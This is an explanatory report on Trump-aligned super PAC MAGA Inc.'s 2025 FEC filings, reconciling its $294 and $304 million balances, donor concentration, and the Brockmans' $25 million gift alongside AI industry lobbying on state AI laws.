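# MAGA Inc.'s year-end 2025 filing and the donors behind its $300 million

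## What MAGA Inc. is and the rules it raises money under

MAGA Inc. is the main super PAC supporting President Donald Trump. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. MAGA Inc. registered with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees money in federal elections, two days after Trump won the presidency in November 2024. In early January 2026, *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* (Schouten, 2026) reported on a newly public filing covering 1 July to 22 December 2025. The group had raised more than $102 million in that time and held more than $294 million, a record sum. The largest gifts in the filing came from Greg Brockman, the president of the AI company OpenAI, and his wife Anna; the company that operates the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com; and the investor Konstantin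 Sokolov. MAGA Inc. filed a separate year-end report on 31 January 2026 to complete its account of 2025.

### The FEC and political committees

Congress set up the FEC in 1975. It has six commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The agency writes the detailed rules, publishes the reports that committees file, and decides complaints. A group becomes a political committee once it takes in or spends more than $1,000 on federal elections in a calendar year. It then has ten days to file a Statement of Organization (Form 1), which names its treasurer, its banks and any affiliated committees, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Hybrid PAC*. From then on, it must report all the money that comes in and goes out.

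The FEC needs four members to act, and it has not had four since 30 April 2025. Without a quorum, it cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, according to Sam Garrett of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Garrett (2025) adds that the law stays in force, staff carry on with routine work, and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. So MAGA Inc. still files reports that the public can read, but nobody at the agency can act on a complaint about it. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026), quoting the New York Times, put the gap at 19 months in early December 2026, the longest in half a century.

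### Why some committees may take unlimited sums

An individual may give an ordinary political action committee, or PAC, no more than $5,000 a year, and corporations and unions may not give to it from their own treasuries. A PAC that follows these rules may give to candidates, also within limits. Money raised this way is called hard money. Soft money is raised outside the limits, source bans and reporting rules of federal election law.

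Two court rulings in 2010 opened a way around the contribution limits and led to super PACs. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not stop corporations from making independent expenditures, meaning spending that calls for a candidate's election or defeat and is not coordinated with a candidate or party. The Court reasoned that such spending does not corrupt because the candidate has not arranged it. Two months later, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that donations to a group that only makes independent expenditures do not corrupt either, so the government has no good reason to cap them.

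The third case concerned the National Defense PAC, a small committee that asked to take unlimited donations into one bank account for independent expenditures while keeping a second, limited account for gifts to candidates. The FEC settled *Carey v. FEC* in August 2011 by agreeing not to enforce the limits against the committee. That October the FEC (2011) extended the same treatment to every PAC without a corporate or union sponsor, provided that it keeps the unlimited money in a separate account (the "non-contribution account"), never mixes the two accounts, and charges each account a share of the overheads that matches its share of the activity. A committee built this way is called a hybrid PAC. The agency said in 2011 that it meant to write a regulation, but its guidance on these accounts still refers to limits that it "no longer enforces".

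These rules apply only if the spending is independent. If a super PAC clears an advertisement with a candidate's campaign, the cost legally counts as an in-kind contribution to that candidate. The FEC's *Nonconnected PAC Operations, Part 2* (2026) confirms that super PACs and non-contribution accounts may not make contributions of any kind. The test for independence applies to each expenditure separately and depends on who paid, what the advertisement says and how its sponsor dealt with the campaign. A committee can therefore be openly devoted to one politician, employ that politician's former staff and still make independent expenditures.

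In 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. Datoc and Quarshie (2026), in *Supreme Court ruling slows rollout of Trump's gargantuan war chest*, described the ruling as partly delaying the use of MAGA Inc.'s money. The ruling did not change the rule for super PACs, which are exempt from contribution limits only if they keep their spending independent. A separate rule bans federal officeholders from controlling any soft money, and a September 2026 complaint accuses Trump of breaking it.

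### A hybrid PAC with one empty account

That complaint comes from the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that presses for stricter enforcement of campaign finance law. The complaint is one side's accusation, but its description of MAGA Inc.'s legal form comes from the committee's own filings. MAGA Inc. is legally a hybrid PAC, with a limited account that could give to candidates and a non-contribution account. The limited account has never received any money. Everything MAGA Inc. has raised has gone into the non-contribution account, so in practice it operates as a super PAC, and calling it one isn't misleading. As a hybrid PAC, though, it could start raising limited donations and giving them to candidates without registering a new committee.

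MAGA Inc.'s *Statement of Organization* (2025) lists Charles Gantt as both treasurer and keeper of the books, at the address of a compliance firm in Beverly, Massachusetts. It names two banks and enters "none" where the form asks for any connected organisation, affiliated committee or sponsoring politician.

### Two committees with nearly the same name

MAGA Inc. followed an earlier committee, Make America Great Again Inc., which registered in September 2022 and was the leading super PAC behind Trump's 2024 campaign. The two share a treasurer and a street address, according to the Campaign Legal Center, and the older committee transferred its leftover funds to the newer one.

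| | Make America Great Again Inc. | MAGA Inc. |
|---|---|---|
| FEC number | C00825851 | C00892471 |
| Registered | 23 September 2022 | 7 November 2024 |
| Legal form | Super PAC | Hybrid PAC |
| Elections | 2022 midterms, 2024 presidential race | 2025 special election, 2026 midterms |

A report by Make America Great Again Inc. (2024) shows that it had about $6.9 million left on 25 November 2024, three weeks after the election, a small sum compared with what donors gave later. MAGA Inc. had by then begun raising its own money. Public Citizen's *Another Trump-Affiliated List You Should See* (2025) lists $23.85 million in contributions between MAGA Inc.'s registration and the end of 2024, including 14 of $1 million or more. Donors therefore gave nearly all of MAGA Inc.'s fund after they knew Trump had won.

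Totals for the two committees are easy to confuse because the amounts are similar and almost everyone, including the FEC in a legal analysis, also called the older one "MAGA Inc." Based on the balances in InfluenceWatch's *Make America Great Again (MAGA) Inc*, the old committee raised about $409.5 million in the 2024 election cycle and spent $456.8 million, including $376.9 million on independent expenditures. The new committee reported just over $400 million in hand in August 2026. Reports that "MAGA Inc." spent $456 million refer to the old committee and the 2024 race.

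Other figures include still more committees. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Builds $274 Million War Chest Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2025) reported that Trump had raised $236 million in six months, a total that combined MAGA Inc. with three leadership PACs (committees that politicians run to support other candidates, under the ordinary limits) and several joint fundraising committees. Make America Great Again PAC, number C00580100, is a separate committee with a different treasurer, and its money is not part of the $300 million. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that it relied in 2025 on $4.8 million from Save America, one of Trump's leadership PACs.

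### Who may give, and what the public learns

The FEC's 2011 statement lists four kinds of donor who may not give even to a non-contribution account, which can otherwise accept unlimited amounts: foreign nationals, federal government contractors, national banks, and corporations chartered by Congress. Ordinary American companies may give as much as they like. Whether a US subsidiary of a foreign group may give depends on whose money it is and who decides to give it.

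The committee must report the name and address of every donor who gives more than $200 in a year, along with the date and amount of each contribution and the donor's running total for the year. For individuals, it must also report an employer and occupation. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025) for the first half of that year, for example, lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen twice, for $500,000 in February and $2.5 million in March. The running total in the second entry is $3 million, which already includes the February contribution, so adding the running totals from both entries would overstate his giving as $3.5 million.

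It is harder to tell who is behind a company's donation. The same report lists $2 million from Alpha Foxtrot, LLC, with a note pointing to a separate entry for the person who owns it. The FEC requires the owner to be named when a limited liability company has a single owner and is not taxed as a corporation. If the company is taxed as a corporation, its name is enough, and the entry for the tobacco group Altria includes a note that it is taxed this way. A donor that is itself a political committee is listed with its FEC number, so readers can look up its donors too.

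Dark money groups, nonprofits that spend on politics without having to name their donors, may give to a super PAC under their own names, so the public learns only the name of the group. The old committee took in $78 million between 17 October and 25 November 2024, and the vast majority came from one such group, Securing American Greatness, according to Sludge's *Trump Got Last-Minute ‘Dark Money’ Injection* (2024). The form also has no field for why a donor gave or what business the donor has with the government.

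In a year without a regular federal election, a committee like MAGA Inc. may report only twice, at the end of July and the end of January, so a donor who gave in the first days of January 2025 could stay unnamed for almost seven months. MAGA Inc.'s filing of early January 2026 was in addition to those two reports, and the committee then switched to monthly reports for the election year. The form also provides for extra reports around particular elections. Large independent expenditures require separate notices within 48 hours, or 24 hours in the last weeks of a race, but these notices show where the money went and do not speed up the naming of donors.

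### How to read a Form 3X

Committees of this type report on FEC Form 3X. Its cover page gives the committee's name and number, the dates covered and the treasurer's signature, with a warning that false statements carry penalties. Next comes a summary page that works like a bank statement, with one column for the period and another for the year to date. The last report that Make America Great Again Inc. filed on the 2024 race shows the arithmetic:

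| Summary line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash at the start of the period | $31,056,087 |
| Plus receipts | $78,045,353 |
| Minus disbursements | $102,222,358 |
| Cash on hand at the close | $6,879,082 |

Two further pages break down receipts and disbursements by type. The schedules that follow list the individual entries, with receipts on Schedule A, most disbursements on Schedule B and independent expenditures on Schedule E.

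A hybrid PAC's filing can mislead because donations to its non-contribution account appear on line 17, "Other Federal Receipts", instead of line 11, "Contributions". The FEC never redesigned the form after the *Carey* settlement and told hybrid PACs to use line 17, which was meant for dividends and interest. MAGA Inc.'s report for the first half of 2025 therefore shows zero contributions and $176.9 million in other receipts. Line 17 can also include bank interest, so a committee's receipts may exceed what its donors gave. Independent expenditures go on line 24, and all other spending from the account, including overheads, goes on line 29.

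### A fund for a president who cannot run again

The Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and Trump won in 2016 and 2024. His campaign seemed to accept this. The Dispatch reported that within days of the 2024 election, the campaign turned its committee into a leadership PAC called Never Surrender. MAGA Inc. then raised far more than any earlier president's supporters had at the same stage. The Brennan Center, a New York policy institute that favours stricter limits on political money, put the total at $305 million by the end of 2025 in *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026). The previous record was $57 million, which groups supporting Joe Biden raised in the year after the 2020 election, when Biden could still seek a second term. In Trump's first term, super PACs supporting him had raised $2.5 million by mid-2017, according to the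 Brennan Center's *Unprecedented Big Money Surge for Super PAC Tied to Trump* (2025).

Super PACs date from 2010, so there are only three earlier post-election years to compare, and only one of them, 2013, followed the election of a president who could not run again, Barack Obama. Still, a five-to-one gap is hard to attribute to a small sample, and the usual motive for such gifts is missing. Donors to a first-term president's super PAC are paying for a re-election campaign, but MAGA Inc.'s donors gave when Trump had no further race to win and more than three years left in office. MAGA Inc. said in a statement carried by Fox News in January 2026 that the money would help other candidates who support Trump's agenda.

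## What the filings show about the $300 million

MAGA Inc. began 2025 with $23,799,995.95 in the bank and ended it with $304,395,525.76. Three reports cover the year: a mid-year report for January to June, the January filing for 1 July to 22 December, and the year-end report for the last nine days of December. News coverage relied mostly on the January filing, which accounts for only about a third of the money raised that year. Several figures seem to conflict because writers treated that filing as covering all of 2025 or all of its second half.

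### The account for 2025

MAGA Inc. began 2025 with about $23.8 million, which remained from gifts it received in the eight weeks after the 2024 election. Public Citizen put those gifts at $23.85 million, so the committee had spent only about $50,000 of them by New Year. Its mid-year report shows that it then took in $176.9 million and spent $4.6 million, leaving $196.1 million on 30 June. It made no independent expenditures in those six months, so all the spending went on overheads and other costs.

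Adding the $102 million in the January filing to the June balance gives about $298 million. Schouten reported a balance of about $294 million on 22 December, so the committee must have disbursed roughly $4 million. The exact year-end balance comes from MAGA Inc.'s report for January 2026, which lists cash on hand on 1 January. The committee's report of 3 December 2026 gives the same figure, to the cent.

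| Period | Receipts | Disbursements | Balance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | | | $23,799,995.95 |
| 1 January to 30 June | $176,908,595.00 | $4,607,652.59 | $196,100,938.36 |
| 1 July to 22 December | about $102 million | about $4 million | about $294 million |
| 23 to 31 December | about $10 million | under $1 million | $304,395,525.76 |
| All of 2025 | about $289 million | about $8.4 million | $304,395,525.76 |

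The yearly totals in the last row can be checked against two sources. *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*, an analysis by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, puts 2025 receipts at more than $289 million. *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, a PaidForPolitics page compiled from FEC data, lists $449.4 million raised and $308.9 million spent in the two-year election cycle up to 14 October 2026. Subtracting what MAGA Inc. reported for 2026 up to that date leaves $289.0 million raised and $8.4 million spent in 2025. With an opening balance of $23.8 million, those figures give a closing balance of $304.4 million, which matches the reported balance.

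MAGA Inc. took in 61% of the year's receipts before July, when it was raising nearly $1 million a day. Between 1 July and 22 December, it raised closer to $600,000 a day. The January filing covered this slower period, but it drew wide attention because it showed the fund close to $300 million and named some very large new donors.

The committee spent only about three cents for every dollar it raised in 2025. That spending included $1.7 million on a special election in Tennessee.

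### $294 million and $304 million

MAGA Inc. held about $294 million on 22 December, the last day the January filing covers, and $304.4 million on 31 December, so both figures are correct.

CNN published two versions of the same story on 2 January 2026. The first gave the $294 million balance from the new filing. The updated version, Schouten's *Trump's super PAC builds $300 million cash stockpile, fueling unrivaled fundraising pace*, gave more than $304 million and attributed it to information the committee had released that day. MAGA Inc. had therefore announced its year-end balance four weeks before it had to report it. But the updated story still used the $102 million figure for money raised, which only ran through 22 December. Adding that to the June balance gives a total at least $5 million short of $304 million, even before subtracting any spending.

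The missing $10 million or so arrived between 23 and 31 December, at over $1 million a day. That is about twice the pace of the preceding months, but nine days are too few to conclude much from, since two $5 million gifts would account for the whole amount.

Other outlets made smaller errors about amounts and dates. Singh (2026) wrote in the Reuters report *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile* that the group had entered the year with almost $300 million, when it had slightly more. Several reports also gave the $102 million as the total for the second half of 2025, when the total was about $112 million. The $10 million difference affects calculations of how much of the money came from a few donors.

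### Why the January filing stops on 22 December

A closing date three days before Christmas looks arbitrary, but it follows from the special election that Tennessee held on 2 December 2025 to fill a vacant House seat. The Federal Election Commission's *Filing Dates for the Tennessee Special Election in the 7th Congressional District* (2025) sets out the rule. A PAC that does not report monthly must file extra reports if it spends money on the special election that it has not already disclosed. There were two possible reports around the December vote:

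| Report | Last day covered | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-election | 12 November 2025 | 20 November 2025 |
| Post-election | 22 December 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Regular year-end | 31 December 2025 | 31 January 2026 |

The post-election report covers activity through the 20th day after the vote and is due on the 30th. The FEC does not extend deadlines for holidays, so this report was due on New Year's Day. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Trump-aligned super PAC enters 2026 midterms with nearly $300M war chest*, dated the filing to that day, Thursday, 1 January, so it is almost certainly the post-election report. MAGA Inc. followed the same timetable after the midterms of 3 November 2026, when it filed a report on 3 December covering activity through 23 November.

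The January filing, a post-election report, starts on 1 July because MAGA Inc.'s previous report, the mid-year one, closed on 30 June. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Special election report notice*, each reporting period begins on the day after the last report closed. If the committee had spent money on the Tennessee general election by 12 November, it would also have had to file a pre-election report, and the January filing would have covered less than six weeks. But Nashville Scene, a local newspaper, traced about $94,000 of MAGA Inc.'s spending on the race to a notice filed on 16 November, four days after the cut-off.

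This timing determined when the public learned the donors' names. If MAGA Inc. had begun advertising a week earlier, everyone who gave between July and mid-November would have been named before Tennessee voted, including the Brockmans, whose money arrived in September. The names would not have been due until 31 January if the committee had stayed out of the race. The filings contain no sign that it chose its dates with disclosure in mind, and it may have bought its advertising in the last weeks of the race because that is when campaigns usually do.

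MAGA Inc. filed its mid-year report on 31 July, the January filing on 1 January, the year-end report on 31 January and its first monthly report on 20 February, each on the day it was due. Between filings, the public balance went out of date. In mid-November, Nashville Scene still described MAGA Inc. as having almost $200 million in cash, the figure for June.

### "Nearly half" or "more than half"

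The best-known claim about the January filing concerns how much of the $102 million came from three donors. Greg Brockman gave $25 million (in other accounts, he and his wife Anna gave it together), the operator of Crypto.com gave $20 million, and Konstantin Sokolov gave $11 million. Singh wrote that they supplied nearly half of the total. Bloomberg Law's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) put the three largest donors' share at more than half.

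Bloomberg was right. The three amounts add up to $56 million, or 55% of $102 million. The share changes a good deal with the total it is measured against:

| Total | Amount | Share from the $56 million |
|---|---|---|
| January filing, 1 July to 22 December 2025 | $102 million | 55% |
| Second half of 2025 | about $112 million | 50% |
| All of 2025 | about $289 million | 19% |

"Nearly half" would fit the full second half of the year if none of the three gave again in the last nine days of December. But Singh was describing the $102 million, so the wording looks like a slip rather than the result of a different method.

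The 19% also needs adjusting because it compares six months of giving by these donors with a full year of giving by everyone. According to NOTUS, Crypto.com's operator gave $30 million in 2025, not $20 million, which brings the three donors' total to $66 million, or 23% of the year's receipts. Brockman's $25 million was nearly a quarter of the January filing, as Schouten reported, but only about 9% of the full year's receipts.

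The fund's largest donors since the 2024 election include three sources that gave more than Sokolov, according to the Brennan Center: the pipeline company Energy Transfer and its head Kelcy Warren ($25 million between them), the dark money group Securing American Greatness (more than $21 million) and the investor Jeffrey Yass ($16 million). Brockman, Crypto.com and Sokolov supplied half of what came in during the second half of 2025, but donors had already given most of the $300 million by then.

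### How few donors gave most of the money

Changing the period does not make the giving look broad. The Brennan Center found that 96% of the money raised since the 2024 election came from donors of $1 million or more, and 62% from donors of $5 million or more. Its total was $305 million, so the percentages translate into roughly these sums:

| Size of donor | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
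| $5 million or more | 62% | $189 million |
| $1 million to just under $5 million | 34% | $104 million |
| Under $1 million | 4% | $12 million |

The committee raised the $305 million over nearly 14 months. That total is close to the $304 million it had in the bank at the end of 2025 only by coincidence, because it had spent some of what it raised. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump amasses $483 million war chest to bolster midterm chances* (2026) gives a higher total, $313 million raised since the election. That agrees with the filings, which show $23.85 million for late 2024 and about $289 million for 2025. The Brennan Center does not explain its lower figure. It may have left out interest or some other kind of receipt, but the $8 million difference would barely change the percentages.

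Sinkewicz counted 25 donations of at least $1 million in the January filing. Public Citizen's *Trump's MAGA Inc. SuperPAC Donor List* counted 58 donors at that level in the first half of the year. The counts aren't exactly comparable, because one person can make several donations, but they suggest that a smaller group gave larger sums in the later filing. The 58 first-half donors gave at most $176.9 million in total, an average of no more than about $3 million each. The average in the January filing could have been as high as $4 million.

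Three more donors each gave $5 million during the period covered by the January filing: Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone; Benjamin Landa, a nursing home operator; and Asha Jadeja, a venture capitalist. Together with the $56 million from the three largest sources, their donations total $71 million, about 70% of the receipts in the filing.

The number of people who decided to give may be even smaller than these figures suggest, because the filings count each named donor separately. Energy Transfer and Warren, who runs the company, count as two donors, as do a husband and wife who each write a cheque. A company's gift may, however, represent the money of many shareholders who had no say in it.

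### Interest and small gifts

Not everything in the receipts came from donors. The report for January 2026 is short enough to take apart completely:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Foris DAX, Inc. (operator of Crypto.com) | $5,000,000.00 |
| Matthew Moroun, an executive at Central Transport | $1,000,000.00 |
| Interest from JPMorgan Chase | $576,721.16 |
| Not itemised | $75.00 |
| Total receipts | $6,576,796.16 |

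Interest made up nearly 9% of that month's receipts and was more than seven times the committee's January spending of $78,060.75. With more than $300 million in the bank and no race to pay for, MAGA Inc. could cover its consultants, lawyers and travel with interest alone.

Interest probably had little effect on the 2025 totals. Six months of interest at the January 2026 amount would come to about $3.5 million, or 3% of receipts in the second half of 2025. Most balances in those months were lower, though interest rates may have been different. Removing the $3.5 million would raise the three largest sources' share of receipts for that period from 50% to between 51% and 52%.

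The remaining $75 is the only sign of small donors in the month, since it falls below the $200 level at which the committee must name a donor. Trump's political operation raises money from ordinary supporters through other groups. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an appeal from Never Surrender, Trump's leadership PAC, for as little as $33.

### How large the fund was by comparison

In August 2025 the Brennan Center compared MAGA Inc.'s midyear fundraising with that of the previous record holders, the groups that supported Joe Biden. MAGA Inc. had raised $198.9 million by the end of June, against $32.5 million for the Biden groups at the same point in 2021. The ratio fell from about six to one at midyear to a little over five to one by the end of December, although the gap in dollars grew. These figures are sums raised, not balances, so they do not depend on how quickly each side spent.

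Comparing MAGA Inc. with another super PAC in 2025 avoids the problem of comparing different presidencies. NOTUS ranked the Congressional Leadership Fund, the super PAC aligned with House Republican leaders, second to MAGA Inc. as a recipient of large individual contributions. The Fund raised about $71.3 million, roughly a quarter of MAGA Inc.'s total. Its donors could expect it to spend their money on winning House seats in the midterms, whereas MAGA Inc. had published no spending plan.

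At the end of December, the Democratic National Committee, the party's House and Senate committees and their super PACs held $167 million between them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. MAGA Inc. alone held 1.8 times that amount. Trump's political committees and the Republican National Committee together held $483 million, 63% of it in MAGA Inc.'s account.

The Democratic figure in that count includes the party's congressional committees and super PACs, while the $483 million leaves out their Republican counterparts, so the full Republican advantage was larger. The count may also miss Democratic money held by groups less closely tied to the party. NOTUS reports that an investment company owned by George Soros gave $52 million to Democracy PAC, a super PAC supporting Democrats, in January 2025. Even if all of that money was unspent and missing from the count, the Democratic total would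 have been $219 million, well below MAGA Inc.'s balance.

MAGA Inc. also had less freedom than a party committee in how it spent its money, because it could not give to candidates or pay for advertising planned with them. The comparison measures the fund's size but gives little indication of how many votes it could win.

### What a filing cannot show

The entries in a filing establish that a gift happened and when the committee received it, but not why the donor gave.

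Jadeja, one of the few large donors who offered a reason, cited the Biden administration's immigration policies and its refusal to discuss the president's health in an email to NOTUS, and said that the gift brought no special privileges "except sincere thank you". The entry in the filing would look the same if a donor had given in the hope of a contract, a pardon or a rule change. A donor's explanation is evidence of motive, but the donor also has the most interest in how the gift looks. The explanation can be checked against lobbying records, the dates of government decisions and accounts from people who were present, none of which appear on Form 3X.

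The form doesn't record promises either. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Trump's fundraising included "MAGA Inc. dinners" at his resorts in Florida and New Jersey. A filing may show that a donor gave the committee $1 million on a given day, but not whether the donor attended one of those dinners, who asked for the money or what they talked about.

The filings do not show who originally supplied some of the money. About 7% of the Brennan Center's total, $21 million, came from Securing American Greatness, which reportedly began 2025 with almost $84 million. The public does not know who supplied the $21 million. A gift from another political committee, such as the $1 million from American Rights and Reform PAC in the mid-year report, is easier to trace. Gifts from companies fall somewhere in between. The January 2026 entry for Foris DAX gives an address in Tyler, Texas, but does not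 mention Crypto.com, so a reader must already know that the two are connected.

MAGA Inc.'s reports also don't show everything a donor has given to causes linked to Trump. The fund for his second inauguration raised $245 million, and private donors are paying for a new White House ballroom that Trump has said could cost $400 million. Schwarzman and Sokolov gave to both the ballroom and MAGA Inc. The filings show that Sokolov gave the super PAC $11 million, but the size of the ballroom gift is undisclosed.

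## Greg and Anna Brockman's $25 million

Greg Brockman is the president and co-founder of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In September 2025 he and his wife Anna gave MAGA Inc. $25 million, more than any other household or company in the January filing. *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*, citing the filing, dates the gift to 12 September, almost sixteen weeks before the public learned of it.

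### One gift, two entries

FEC records show that Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. The Independent's *Trump-affiliated super PAC saw lots of first-time donors giving $1m* gives the same split. A second report in The Independent, based on an NBC News analysis of FEC records, says both gifts arrived on the same day. Schouten and Bloomberg Law credited Greg Brockman alone, while NOTUS and the Brennan Center credited the couple.

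The Brockmans were the largest donors in the January filing only if their gifts are combined. Counted separately, they come after the operator of Crypto.com, which gave $20 million and ranks first, and each is just ahead of Konstantin Sokolov, who gave $11 million.

Crypto.com's operator gave $30 million over the whole of 2025, more than the Brockmans' combined $25 million. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) nevertheless calls Greg Brockman the super PAC's largest donor of 2025, and the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, says the same of the couple. Both seem to have applied the January filing's ranking to the full year.

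Couples often split a donation because the law caps what each person may give, but MAGA Inc.'s account has no cap, so splitting did not let the Brockmans give more. They may simply have made the decision together. InternetUA's *Дружина співзасновника OpenAI стала одним із найбільших спонсорів Республіканської партії* (2026), a summary of a Vanity Fair profile of Anna Brockman, quotes an industry source who calls her influential and no silent helper. It puts the couple's fortune at almost $30 billion, which would make the gift less than 0.1% of their wealth.

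### From $2,700 to $50 million

Greg Brockman had almost no history as a political donor. NOTUS found that his largest federal contribution before September 2025 was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016. That was then the most an individual could give a candidate for one election. NOTUS also cites a report in The Information that his new giving surprised some people close to him.

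That same autumn, the couple gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that they split this gift equally too. The other large donors were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Together, the four gave $75 million of the $75.5 million the super PAC had raised by 31 March 2026.

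Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push*, described its targets as tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them. The network wants one set of national rules in place of separate state laws. According to Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology money in politics, the network copied its design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. Leading the Future has separate committees for supporting Democrats and Republicans, plus a dark money group called Build American AI.

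The lead super PAC passes money to its affiliates, which pay for the campaigning. In December 2025, for example, it gave $5 million to a committee called American Mission. It had spent $24.4 million by the end of March 2026, yet the Transformer tracker still listed no independent expenditures under its name in early June. One early target was Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running for Congress as an advocate of AI safeguards. Gold reported in February 2026, in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, that the group had already paid for advertisements against him.

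Totals for the group vary, as MAGA Inc.'s do, because writers count different things. Leading the Future told NOTUS that its whole network, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and began 2026 with $70 million. The $125 million is about $50 million more than the lead super PAC had reported receiving by March. Some of the difference belongs to the affiliates, and some may be money donors had pledged but not yet paid.

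Leading the Future had announced $50 million from the Brockmans, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the second half never came. The Revolving Door Project's claim that Brockman has given the group at least $50 million is therefore wrong, since only half that amount arrived. The group still put $55.7 million into the midterms, according to Stan.

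### The reasons Brockman gave

Brockman explained his political giving in a post on X on New Year's Eve, the day before MAGA Inc.'s filing became public. He wrote that he and his wife had begun "getting involved politically, including through political contributions", according to NOTUS. He argued that the country had to work closely with the people building AI to develop the technology responsibly and stay competitive. He also praised Trump's administration for its "willingness to engage directly with the AI community", according to Schouten.

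He later gave similar explanations. In an early 2026 interview with Wired, he presented himself as an apolitical founder who wanted AI to benefit everyone. Gizmodo, in a hostile account of the interview, noted that he would not discuss the conduct of federal immigration agents. By autumn he was describing himself and his wife as donors whose single issue was AI.

That fits the gift to Leading the Future, which works on AI policy and supports candidates of both parties, but it fits the gift to MAGA Inc. less well. MAGA Inc. says it will use its money to help candidates who support Trump's agenda, which covers immigration, trade and much else. The Brockmans gave the two groups the same amount, while Andreessen, whose interest in AI policy is just as plain, gave Leading the Future more than eight times what he gave MAGA Inc. in the first half of 2025.

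In his post, Brockman does give a reason for donating to Trump in particular: Trump was listening to the industry. A donor can sincerely want to reward that and also want it to continue. Brockman doesn't distinguish between the two motives in the post, and he may not do so in his own mind.

### Whether the gift was OpenAI's

OpenAI says it had no part in the donations. In February 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told staff in a memo that OpenAI would not give to super PACs or political nonprofits. He told Gold that the company wanted to keep control of its own political spending. The memo came the same week that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, announced $20 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for more AI regulation.

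The company went further on 1 June, when OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that it had never given to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and had no employee-funded PAC. The statement said that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed that group nor had "visibility into their operations". It does not name MAGA Inc. Only its general line that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI" covers the $25 million to Trump's super PAC.

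The FEC records list both contributions under the spouses' names, which supports OpenAI on the narrow question of who paid. The critics who discuss the contributions offer no evidence that OpenAI supplied the money.

In other ways, the Brockmans' giving is harder to separate from OpenAI. Lehane took part in early conversations about founding Leading the Future, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo cites. When NOTUS asked about the Brockmans' giving, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the New Year's Eve post. And as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman benefits from policies that help the company, even when he gives his own money. But the rest of OpenAI's leadership did not join the Brockmans in funding Trump's super PAC, and other executives gave far less in 2025. Chief executive Sam Altman's largest listed gifts were $7,000 to a fundraising committee for the Democratic senator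 Mark Warner and $6,600 to Virginia's Democratic Party.

### What the industry wanted from Washington

AI companies' main request in 2025 was federal pre-emption, a national rule that overrides state AI laws. Industry leaders, including OpenAI executives, argued that complying with different state rules would slow innovation. Opponents saw pre-emption without a strong federal law as a way to have hardly any rules.

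In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that sought to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal grants.

The order did not produce a national law, and in February 2026 Gold described the single federal policy it called for as still to be established. By September OpenAI was asking for stricter rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and said the company would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted. Axios reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) that OpenAI had just hired three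 senior people for state policy, including Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader.

California's AI law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026. The Illinois law is a setback for the network the Brockmans funded. In May, Build American AI supported an Illinois AI bill but objected to its requirement for outside audits of the most advanced models. In July, the state enacted the country's first law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster that month.

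The industry did better with the White House on federal oversight. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order setting up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to advanced models up to 90 days before release. David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, reportedly took the industry's objections to Trump the night before, and Trump dropped the order. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days, according to Gizmodo, which obtained a draft of the original. The signed version kept the section stressing that the scheme was voluntary and authorised no mandatory licensing.

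### Did the money come before the policy?

The Brockmans gave in September, and Trump signed the order against state AI laws in December. Some critics base their case mainly on that sequence. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) relays a similar argument from The Lever, an investigative news outlet, about tech leaders' donations and the loss of a regulatory safeguard, with the tagline "money in, regulations out".

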